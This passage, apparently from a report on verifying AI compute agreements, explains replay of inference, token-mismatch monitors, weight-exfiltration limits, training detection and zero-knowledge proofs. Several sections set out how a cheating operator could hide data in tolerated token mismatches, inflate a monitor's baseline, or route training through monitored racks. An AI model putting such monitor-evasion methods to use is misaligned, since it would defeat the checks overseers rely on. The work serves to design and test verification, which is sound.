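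AI chips use low-precision numbers and split each long sum among many circuits. The chip's design fixes how it adds small groups of products. Beyond that, the order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Different software versions contain different kernels, and the software also selects among them based on the size of the tables to be multiplied. That size changes with the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together.

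Batch size is a particular problem because it varies with the number of people using the service. In a 2025 article quoted by Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying load as the main reason AI services give inconsistent answers. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In a Thinking Machines test cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 runs of the same prompt with random choice turned off produced 80 different answers.

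### Holding the conditions fixed

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether these differences disappear when the replay matches the original run's conditions. Cankaya used rented Nvidia chips and unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. The experiments fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and its kernel, the batch size, and how the model was divided among chips.

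Under these conditions, the results of repeated runs were identical in every bit. Different chips of the same type gave identical results, and so did chips of different types that shared the same arithmetic circuits, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from 4 to 16 bits per weight.

Some models with compressed weights were an exception. Cankaya traced the problem to atomicAdd, an operation in which many parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order varies unpredictably from run to run, and it was the only source of true randomness in the experiments. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one kernel and identical results with another. An operator could therefore often fix this by changing a setting, and Cankaya says that kernels with the problem have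 become rare in modern inference software.

For an exact replay, the prover must record the chip type, the weights, the software and how the model is divided among chips, all of which rarely change. It must also record the batch size, which does change but takes only one whole number per forward pass. Services that mix prompt processing and answer generation in the same pass must record a little more. With this information, the prover can no longer blame rounding for a mismatch. It could still blame a hardware fault, but such faults should be rare and should be no more common in suspicious records than in others.

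### Imitating the chip in software

An exact replay would normally need the same type of chip as the original run. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. Some of those steps follow no public standard. To reproduce the chip's shortcut for computing exponentials, for example, Cankaya ran it on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

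The emulator reproduced parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on four types of chip. In one test of the model's attention calculation, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the real chip. Emulation would let a verifier check the prover's work without owning any Nvidia chips, though there is a separate dispute over which side's machines should do the checking.

Emulation is slow, but random sampling keeps the workload small. Cankaya's example is a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight. Checking 3,200 requests with an average of 6,000 tokens each takes

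2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Three large server processors could do that much arithmetic in a day. Imitating the order of the sums would take at least ten times as long, so the verifier would need about 30 processors. In the most demanding case, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, it would need about 2,750. These are estimates, since nobody has run the emulator at this scale.

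The estimate also assumes the 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, which weakens the sampling. A cheater could put all the false records into 0.1% of the batches, and a verifier who checked 50 whole batches would then have only a 5% chance of finding any. The verifier would do better to draw each request from a different batch. That should be possible, because the result in Cankaya's experiments depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their content.

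The emulator has been shown to reproduce a full forward pass on only one type of chip, the A100, with texts of up to 250 tokens. On the H100, it failed at one step for 100-token texts because Nvidia's software switched to a secret kernel, although longer texts matched. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and include most frontier models. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, so adding support for them looks like an engineering task. The published comparisons appear to process whole texts at once, whereas a chatbot generates its answers token by token, with different kernels. The experiments did not cover training, which uses more operations like atomicAdd.

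### What deterministic software costs

An operator can use batch-invariant kernels instead of recording the batch size. These kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the chip is processing. They run somewhat slower, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely.

| Software | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | About 20% |
| Thinking Machines, 2025, as measured against SGLang | 61.5% |
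| SGLang, 2025 | 34.35% |
| Thinking Machines, production training | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | "Minimal", no figure |

The 20% comes from Cankaya, who describes it as lost throughput. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the 61.5% and the lower figure for SGLang, another program for running models. The two figures for Thinking Machines' 2025 software probably differ because the 20% covers only matrix multiplications, while the 61.5% covers a complete system. The 5% is for the company's production training runs, which are a different job and probably use better-tuned software.

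If LMSYS's percentages mean extra running time, SGLang's deterministic mode would have reduced an operator's inference capacity by about 26%, and the Thinking Machines version by 38%. DeepSeek's technical report from April 2026 describes the overhead as minimal across its kernels and negligible for generating answers. The loss therefore seems to depend mostly on how much work an operator puts into its kernels. A large AI company could probably keep it to a few per cent, while a company using free software from 2025 would have lost far more. An operator can avoid nearly all of this loss by using ordinary kernels and recording the batch size.

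Batch-invariant kernels also remove one way to detect undeclared requests, because adding a request to a batch doesn't change the other outputs. With ordinary kernels, an undeclared request usually changes the rounding of the declared ones, so an exact replay at the declared batch size fails. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels sensitive to whatever the verifier wants to check.

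Even ordinary kernels don't always reveal the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, batch size had no effect on the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt on OpenRouter is longer than that, at around 5,400 tokens. While the model was generating answers, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer.

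Baker and colleagues describe another way to hide spare capacity. The prover could submit code containing calculations that don't affect the output, claim the chip time for them, and never run them. An exact match would show that the output was right, but not that the chips had spent all the declared time producing it.

### Accepting near misses

A verifier that can't reproduce the exact conditions can check whether a mismatch is small enough for rounding to explain it. This works much better if the verifier knows the seed. Many programs choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number to each, and picking the highest total. Suppose "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 5.3 and 5.4, so the model should write "dog". If the record shows "cat", it is wrong by a margin of 0.1, which rounding might explain, whereas a margin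 of 3 would be much more suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues call this margin the Token-DiFR score. With temperature *T*, a setting that controls how random the answers are, it is

margin = (score of expected token + *T* × its random number) − (score of recorded token + *T* × its random number).

They tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. More than 98% of tokens matched on replay. Averaging the margins over 300 tokens was enough to detect that a prover had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Detecting that only the KV cache had been compressed to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

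Differences between chips weaken the test. When the verifier accepted results from both A100 and H200 chips as honest, it could no longer use the average margin for one of the models to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Cankaya ran into a similar problem when replaying A100 work on an H100. Compressing the weights with a different method produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the chips, but a false batch size didn't stand out.

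A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The prover stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal state at each token, and the replay server compares it with the fingerprint it computes itself. But this checks only that the model has processed the text. The prover could write any message, run the model over it, and store a valid fingerprint. To find hidden messages, the verifier has to check how the model chose the tokens.

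### How much can hide in the mismatches?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information a cheat could hide in token choices that the verifier would accept. The paper considers a company whose server has been hacked, but the calculation also applies to a dishonest prover. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, the choice of token can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. That is zero bits if only one token is acceptable and at most three if eight are.

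In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of these, a cheat could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token. They call this a very simplified model, since a cheat could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they measured a limit on hidden data of under 0.5% of the information in the traffic, while flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the 0.5% refers to the roughly 17 bits needed to pick one token from the model's vocabulary, the limit is just under 0.1 bits per token.

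A false-alarm rate that looks small for one token is a serious problem for a data centre that produces billions of them. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (October 2026) replayed honest answers from four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found mismatches in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of the answers contained at least one. They then treated Rinberg and colleagues' most serious category of mismatch as an automatic alarm. It went off in at least 98% of the honest series of 250 answers and missed every attack by a cheat who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the test shows that their rule needs such a method, not that their limit on hidden information is wrong.

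Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues let the evidence build up over many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a certain margin and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often that happens in honest answers. The factor λ sets how much each answer changes the score, and the monitor chooses it using only earlier answers. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different margin. For honest traffic, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

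This monitor caught every cheat who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A cheat who knows the seed can change tokens only where two candidates are nearly tied, so that the changes look like rounding errors. The monitor still caught all such attacks on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030, because honest mismatches with wide margins were more common on that model. A prover in an AI agreement would know the seed because it runs the sampling software.

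A test longer than 250 answers might expose the slower leaks, but only if they raise the mismatch rate above what the verifier accepts as normal. A hostile prover could also try to raise that accepted rate by choosing an unusually noisy set-up from the start, because the monitor learns what is normal from trusted traffic on the same model and software. Leaks would then be harder to distinguish from normal mismatches. Exact replay prevents this, so it seems worth the extra record-keeping wherever the software allows it.

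### Limiting unexplained information

If the verifier can predict almost every token, very little of a rack's output can carry secret messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, bases a verification scheme on this idea. As with the taps, a device records commitments to the traffic and the verifier picks outputs at random, but here the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well. Anything the computation does not predict counts as unexplained information, which might contain the results of undeclared work. If the replay gives a token probability *p*, the token contains log₂(1/*p*) bits of unexplained information, or about 0.014 bits at 99% and one bit at 50%.

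The paper describes a planned prototype and gives no measured limit, but figures from the other experiments show how such a limit could affect training. The table assumes a 72-chip rack that produces 720,000 tokens per second and a cheater who wants to send a 27-gigabyte compressed update after every five minutes of training.

| Hidden information per token | Sent per rack | Time to send one update | Training slowdown |
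|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (nobody checks the answers) | 1.4 MB per second | 5 hours | 60 times |
| 0.1 bits (roughly Rinberg and colleagues' limit) | 9 KB per second | 35 days | 10,000 times |
| 0.03 bits (undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 2.7 KB per second | 116 days | 33,000 times |

Replay would therefore act like a much tighter bandwidth cap without slowing the rack's answers. The calculation applies only if the taps surround each rack, not just the building, and the racks have no other way to communicate. It also covers only outgoing data, so a hidden cluster could still send updates to the monitored racks as prompts.

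## Does a successful replay show that the work was not training?

A matching replay shows that the declared program, given the recorded inputs, produces the recorded outputs. A training step can pass this test as easily as a chat answer. The training step's inputs are the current weights, running averages and a batch of text, and its output is a new set of weights. If the prover records these honestly, a replay server can repeat the step and get a match.

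Researchers already check training by replaying parts of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier re-runs random segments of a declared training run. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar check based on gradients. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the researchers set the tolerances from the first 100 steps and then checked 3,000 honest steps. The check wrongly rejected none of them by one measure and 0.4% by another.

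Such methods suit a site whose agreement permits training. If the operator has promised only to serve users, the verifier has to know that the computation was permitted as well as correct. The network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues does not address whether the computation was permitted.

### Approved models and code

The simplest rule lets a site run only certain models. The two sides keep a list that pairs a hash of each model's weights with a hash of the software that runs it, and a replay passes only if it uses a pair from the list. Cankaya would extend the list to scaffolds, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. *Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* (2025) gives Llama 3.3 70B as an example of a model states could probably let each other run in large quantities. For one fixed model, it may be easier to put the chips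 in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together, a method the paper also describes.

A list rules out serving a secretly trained model, and it also rules out open training as long as nobody approves a program that trains. But approved software could contain a hidden routine that changes the weights whenever a prompt includes a certain phrase, and a replay of that prompt would match perfectly. Somebody therefore has to examine each program, but only once, before adding it to the list.

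The burden depends on how often the operator changes its models or software. An operator that serves an old open model may need a few new entries a year. A company that releases new weights every month and new software every day would need 12 model approvals and 365 software approvals a year. If each review took a week, every security fix would be delayed by a week. The burden would be even greater for cloud providers, because each customer's fine-tuned model would need its own entry.

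If the verifier approved new weights quickly, a developer could train a model on a hidden cluster, submit it every week as a routine update, and then use thousands of monitored racks to produce attempts for the next round of reinforcement learning. So the verifier needs evidence of where new weights came from. Replaying segments of the run that produced them would help, but under *SciCheck*'s protocol as described, a developer could submit segments from one run and the final model from another. To prevent this, the paper proposes comparing hashes to check that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends at the submitted model.

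### Reading the program

After a successful replay, someone still has to decide whether the program trains a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip, lists several ways to examine programs, such as scanning them automatically or having the prover declare a graph of every operation.

An examiner would look for a backward pass. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. Training changes the table after each batch by

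*W* ← *W* − η*e* *x*ᵀ,

where *e* describes how the layer's output should change to reduce the error and η sets the size of the step. Inference leaves *W* alone. A natural rule is therefore that programs may read weights but never overwrite them.

A prover can write the same calculation in endlessly many ways, and no examiner can recognise it in all of them. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, a perfect detector of training would have to handle a program that runs some other program A and then, if A ever finishes, trains a model. The detector would have to work out whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

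The theorem is less of an obstacle to replay than it sounds, because the recorded jobs have already finished and a replay server can log every operation a program carried out on a particular input. The two sides could also allow only programs in a restricted form, such as a fixed graph of operations with no open-ended loops. Otherwise the verifier has to reject anything it can't understand, which will cause some false alarms.

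Even a perfectly readable program can be hard to classify. Some language models keep a small table *S* as a memory of the conversation and update it after each token:

*S* ← *S* − β(*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ.

Here *k* and *v* are lists of numbers computed from the token, and β sets the size of the change. This update is the same as a training step for a tiny layer that should output *v* when given *k*. Banning such updates would ban ordinary chat services, but allowing them would let a prover call a huge trainable model a "memory". The verifier therefore has to consider how big the table is and how long it lasts, as well as the formula.

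A verifier could also look for signs of training outside the program. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying work by power consumption would probably be difficult, but that temporary access to the prover's code could help by providing correctly labelled examples. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report more encouraging results in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train in sync, the site's power use rises and falls with each training step. On simulated data, a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

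Of eight ways to hide the rhythm of training, only extreme variation in the work per step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs over a day. In small training experiments, varying the work this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. The detection method looks for chips that train in sync, so it probably wouldn't detect racks that only produce attempts for a hidden cluster.

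### Limiting what an output may depend on

A verifier might hope to prove that the chips did only the allowed computation. *Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* tries to define this but finds the definition too strict. Even an honest forward pass would fail it, because the pass produces many intermediate results and each counts as a different computation.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, take another approach. They call a site's work compartmentalised if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs that all stay within agreed limits. Write *P* for a frozen bundle of weights and software to which the prover has committed in advance. For every pair, the output must satisfy

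output = *P*(input),

with at most *a* bytes of input, *b* bytes of output and *c* arithmetic operations. The verifier checks a random sample of the pairs by replay. Nobody has to read *P*, so the prover can keep the model and its code secret.

The argument is that inference naturally has this property and frontier training can't have it. A chat answer depends on a fixed model and a conversation, whereas a training step depends on everything the model has learned so far, which is not in the frozen bundle. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing frontier training, even if it used a training algorithm designed to fool the checks.

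In an example from one of the paper's authors, a million-token conversation takes up about 2 megabytes. To replay a training step for Kimi K3, a very large open model, the server would need the model's weights and running averages, which take up about 10 to 20 terabytes. The same comparison works for the other things a cheat might want to send.

| What the input contains | Size | Multiple of a 2 MB limit |
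|---|---|---|
| A million-token conversation | 2 MB | 1 |
| A low-rank update for a trillion-weight model | 8 GB | 4,000 |
| One update compressed as in Covenant-72B | 27 GB | 13,500 |
| A trillion tokens of training text | 2 TB | 1 million |
| The saved state of a large training run | 10–20 TB | 5–10 million |

A trillion tokens is a small training set, since companies pretrain modern models on 30 to 100 times as much. The limit on arithmetic guards against a cheat who might send a recipe for the trained model instead of the model itself. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a gradient can always be sent as the text that produced it, which can be a million times smaller than the gradient. But a rack that receives only the text has to repeat the training to recover the result, which for a trillion tokens takes at least a million times as much computation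 as reading the conversation.

### Cutting training into small pieces

A cheater could try to get around these limits by splitting the work among monitored racks and combining the results elsewhere. For example, each rack could compute how the frozen model should change to fit a different batch of text, compress the result to fit the output limit, and send it to a hidden cluster. But all these results are computed from the same frozen weights, so together they amount to a single training step with a very large batch. For the next step, the racks would need the updated weights, which are too large for the input limit.

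*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that training a strong model takes at least thousands of sequential steps, and that developers' batches are already about as large as is useful. If the agreement let the prover replace the frozen weights only once a week, 2,000 steps would take 38 years. The scheme's value therefore depends on how often *P* may change, and operators who update often will want to change it more often.

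A prover could also commit to a general-purpose calculator instead of a model, and feed it weights and data together in tiny pieces. At two bytes per number, a 2-megabyte input has room for a table of 600 by 600 weights and the matching values for 1,000 tokens. Multiplying them takes about 720 million operations. A 400-gigabit link could deliver 26,000 pieces a second, enough for 19 trillion operations a second. By Lucid Computing's figures, a GB200 rack can do about 15,000 times as much, so it would be idle nearly all the time. If bandwidth were capped at 10 megabytes per second, the rack could do about 77 million times as much as the link could supply.

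It is less clear what would happen if developers built a model out of many small, independent experts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites a model split into 32 such experts. If that model were 100 gigabytes, each expert would be about 3 gigabytes. For each expert to fit in a 2-megabyte input, the model would need 50,000 of them. The author knows of no near-frontier model that anyone has split into pieces that small while keeping its performance, but sees no strong argument that it can't be done.

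### Reinforcement learning

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is real inference, which makes it a problem for all three approaches. The model being trained normally generates the attempts, and its weights change every few minutes. If the site may run only approved weights, attempts by the newer versions fail the replay.

A cheat could smuggle out some of the model's attempts through the small mismatches that the verifier tolerates. If 1% of the output can be sent this way, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that the cheat would send only the best 1% of attempts, and might lose little because most attempts teach the model almost nothing. In one published experiment, performance began to drop when the developers kept only one attempt in 16. The post calls for reducing the leak to less than 0.01% of traffic, which would mean discarding all but one attempt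 in 10,000.

An operator would not need to disguise attempts generated by the approved model. A thousand racks that each produce 720,000 tokens per second would generate about 62 trillion tokens a day, roughly as much text as developers use to pretrain a modern model. A hidden cluster could train on the best of it. The approved model could also grade the hidden model's work, submitted as ordinary prompts. Every replay would match, although the attempts would come from an increasingly outdated model.

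*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stronger claim that a developer might want to prove: none of the work in its data centres contributed to a large training run. Replay can't establish this for attempts at tasks, because it depends on what somebody does with the answers after they leave the rack. The verifier would need rules about who may receive the outputs, or would have to search sampled prompts for signs of mass data production, such as the same task repeated dozens of times. This evidence would be ambiguous, because companies also repeat tasks to test their products.

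Compartmentalisation may be weakest against reinforcement learning too, because a model can learn from very little information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so the scores from 16 million attempts fit in 2 megabytes. Rebuilding the improved model from those scores would mean repeating the run, which would exceed the limit on arithmetic, so a cheat would need to send the changes more directly. The smallest low-rank update, whose thin tables are one number wide, would take about 500 megabytes for a trillion-weight model. Two megabytes could change only about 60 of the model's roughly 15,000 tables. It is not known how much a model could gain from so small a change, and the case for compartmentalisation partly depends on the answer.

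### When inference includes learning

One critic of inference-only agreements expects companies to broaden the meaning of "inference" until it includes ordinary training, and thinks this began when models started reasoning at length before answering. Companies would have an incentive to do this, because an agreement that bans training but permits inference would favor any product that learns without changing its official weights.

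Such a product needs only ordinary technology. An assistant could write a lesson to a file after every task and read the whole file before the next one. Its weights would never change, so a rule against overwriting them wouldn't apply, and a check against an approved list would find nothing wrong. Yet after a million tasks the assistant might be much better at its job, and the company could copy the file to every other assistant it runs.

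Compartmentalisation lets the assistant depend on up to 2 megabytes of data beyond the frozen model, whether its owner calls that data notes, memory or training. The two sides would then argue about the size of the limit instead of what to call the data. An hour of compressed high-definition video takes up about 2.25 gigabytes, so an operator whose customers want an assistant that can watch an hour-long recording will ask for a limit more than 1,000 times higher. That higher limit would leave room for a 2-gigabyte low-rank update to a trillion-weight model.

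## Can zero-knowledge proofs check the work without revealing it?

A replay server needs the model, the software and the users' conversations in order to repeat a sample of the prover's work. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The prover does all the computing on its own machines and sends the verifier a certificate that the verifier can check on an ordinary processor.

Suppose the prover claims that an approved model wrote a certain answer. It has already published a commitment to the model's weights. It must now show that it knows weights that match the commitment and turn the recorded prompt into the recorded answer. If the claim is false, the proof fails except with a tiny probability, which *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts at about one in 10³¹ for a recent proof system. If the claim is true, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights, because the prover masks what it sends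 with random numbers.

The prover could prove other claims the same way, for example that an output depended on no more than 2 megabytes of input. The two sides still have to agree on a claim that rules out training.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

A proof is only useful if checking it takes much less work than the original computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and Freivalds' algorithm is a quick way to check a multiplication.

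Let table *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover says that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say *r* = (3, 5), and multiplies *B* by them:

*Br* = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61).

It then multiplies *A* by this result, and *C* by *r*:

*A*(*Br*) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)

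*Cr* = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379).

The results match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 384 and the check would have failed. A cheat who knew *r* beforehand could make two errors that cancel out, for instance by changing 43 to 48 and 50 to 47. The prover therefore has to commit to *C* before anyone chooses *r*. If each random number has two billion possible values, a false table has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

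With such small tables, the check saves no work. But multiplying two tables with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 550 billion multiplications, and checking the result takes about 200 million, or 2,700 times fewer.

The verifier sees all three tables in this simple version, but in a zero-knowledge system the prover only commits to them. A related method called sumcheck then reduces a claim about millions of hidden numbers to a claim about one random combination of them, which the prover can prove against the commitment. The verifier doesn't have to send the random numbers, because the prover can derive them by hashing its commitments, which it can't do until the commitments are fixed.

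The prover does much more work than the verifier because it must commit to the intermediate numbers as well as the result. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers.

### Why the proofs use whole numbers

Freivalds' algorithm assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Computing *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* involves adding the same quantities in different orders, so rounding can make the two differ even when the prover is honest. The check would then reject correct work, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first and replace functions such as exponentials with lookup tables.

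Whole numbers create another problem, because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 3 + 5 = 1, so a prover could pass off 1 as the sum of 3 and 5. Solberg's system wraps around at about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a language model can reach 500 million, so the proof also has to show that no number went past the limit. Older systems avoided this by using primes larger than any value the model could produce, but arithmetic with such large numbers is slower.

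The proof then covers a whole-number copy of the model, which differs slightly from the model most operators run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in tests of Anthropic's proof system FlashProve, none of 192 replies generated with ordinary chip arithmetic matched the copy's top-ranked token at every position. The top-ranked token in Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

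An operator could avoid the mismatch by serving the copy instead of the original. This may reduce quality only slightly. Solberg's copies of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, an exam-style test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the operator would have to replace its serving software with a version that does exactly the arithmetic in the proof.

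If the operator keeps its ordinary software, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheating operator can hide messages in them. In one set of experiments with tiny models, the mismatches could carry about 0.3 bits per token. At that rate, a rack producing 720,000 tokens per second could leak 27 kilobytes per second, so sending a 27-gigabyte compressed training update would take almost 12 days. If the rack trained for five minutes between updates, training would be about 3,300 times slower, which is still above the target of 1,000. Proving the chip's exact rounding would close this channel, but proving took around ten times as long in those experiments.

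### From minutes per pass to 100 tokens per second

For years, the standard objection to these proofs was that they took too long to compute. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that proving one forward pass took 803 seconds, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. They also cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

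FlashProve is much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system, developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions, on 2 November. It was tested on a whole-number version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second, and that a 24-thread processor checked the 19-megabyte proof for a 1,024-token request in 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

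FlashProve used roughly 72 times as much chip time as the program vLLM needed to read the same text, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times in other published systems that report such a comparison, and measured slowdowns of 249 to 341 times for a single model layer. The million-fold figure often cited in discussions of AI treaties is therefore out of date for whole-number proofs.

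| System | Largest model in its main tests | Proving time | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass | Weights |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion weights (17 billion used per token) | 9 seconds of chip time for 1,024 tokens | Weights |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No guarantee |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds for a sample of the work | Weights, hidden prompts and reasoning |

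FlashProve still falls short of what a commercial service needs. It handles no more than 1,024 tokens at a time, and it assumes the model always picks the highest-scoring token, while most services choose partly at random. Solberg's system, Sable, handles 16,384 tokens, random choices made from an agreed seed, and the rule for when an answer ends. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the hidden numbers. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A verifier in an AI agreement would need FlashProve's secrecy and Sable's coverage in one system.

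*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, aims to prove the arithmetic that chips actually perform. The prover commits to the results of each block of the computation, then proves that the results in a random selection of blocks fall within a margin that rounding can explain. Song reports that the argument for secrecy is unfinished for the fastest version.

By default, the system accepts an answer even if just under half of the computation behind it is wrong. Song chose this threshold to catch companies that secretly swap in a cheaper model, which makes nearly every block wrong. The threshold is much too loose for an AI agreement, because a state could skip almost half of the declared work and use the chip time for training. Lowering it to 10% raises the number of checks per answer from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

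Checks could be much faster if the verifier were allowed to see small parts of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate results of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the numbers along a random path through the model. In the same paper's tests, a zkLLM proof of a similar run took 388 seconds. But each check exposes some weights, so repeated checks would reveal more and more of the model.

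### Proving one conversation in a billion

If proving a workload takes a hundred times as much computation as running it, an operator that proved everything would need about a hundred chips for every chip serving users. Sampling avoids this, as it does with replay, because the operator proves only the records the verifier picks.

Sampling seems to make even very slow proofs practical. In the same experiments with tiny models, proving one token with the chip's exact rounding took over a million times as long as computing it. Suppose the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs. It can then prove

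0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

of its tokens, or one in a billion. A cheat could falsify about a billion tokens before the verifier should expect to catch one. At two bytes per token, that is 2 gigabytes, too little for even one compressed update of a trillion-weight model.

This calculation leaves out the work of processing the context. A model's choice of each token depends on the keys and values stored for every earlier token in the conversation, so a proof has to show that those were right too. Proving one token at the end of a 10,000-token conversation therefore means proving about 10,000 tokens' worth of work. The same budget then covers only one token in 10¹³, so a cheat could on average falsify 10 trillion tokens, or about 20 terabytes, before being caught.

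If a cheat falsifies whole conversations, the verifier can't recover the lost factor by having each proof check a whole conversation. The cheat can still get a billion of them through, with 10,000 false tokens in each. Shorter answers would cut the total to 1.2 terabytes if only 600 tokens of each conversation were the model's own output, but faster proofs help more.

| Cost of proving, compared with computing | Conversations proved | False data per expected detection |
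|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | 1 in a billion | 20 TB |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 10 million | 200 GB |
| 100 times | 1 in 100,000 | 2 GB |

The table assumes that 0.1% of the site's computing power goes to proofs and that all 10,000 tokens of each false conversation are the model's output. For a 95% chance of catching a cheat, rather than one catch on average, the verifier has to accept three times as much false data.

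With a million-fold overhead, sampled proofs would be a poor defence against single large transfers. The verifier could expect its first detection only after 20 terabytes had been sent, which is enough for twenty copies of a one-terabyte model, 2,500 low-rank updates of 8 gigabytes each, or the entire saved state of a large training run. Sampled proofs should still catch a frontier training run spread over many racks. If 440 racks each send a 27-gigabyte update, one round of exchanges takes 12 terabytes, so the verifier could expect its first detection during the second round. A three-month run with an exchange after every five minutes of training would have about 26,000 rounds.

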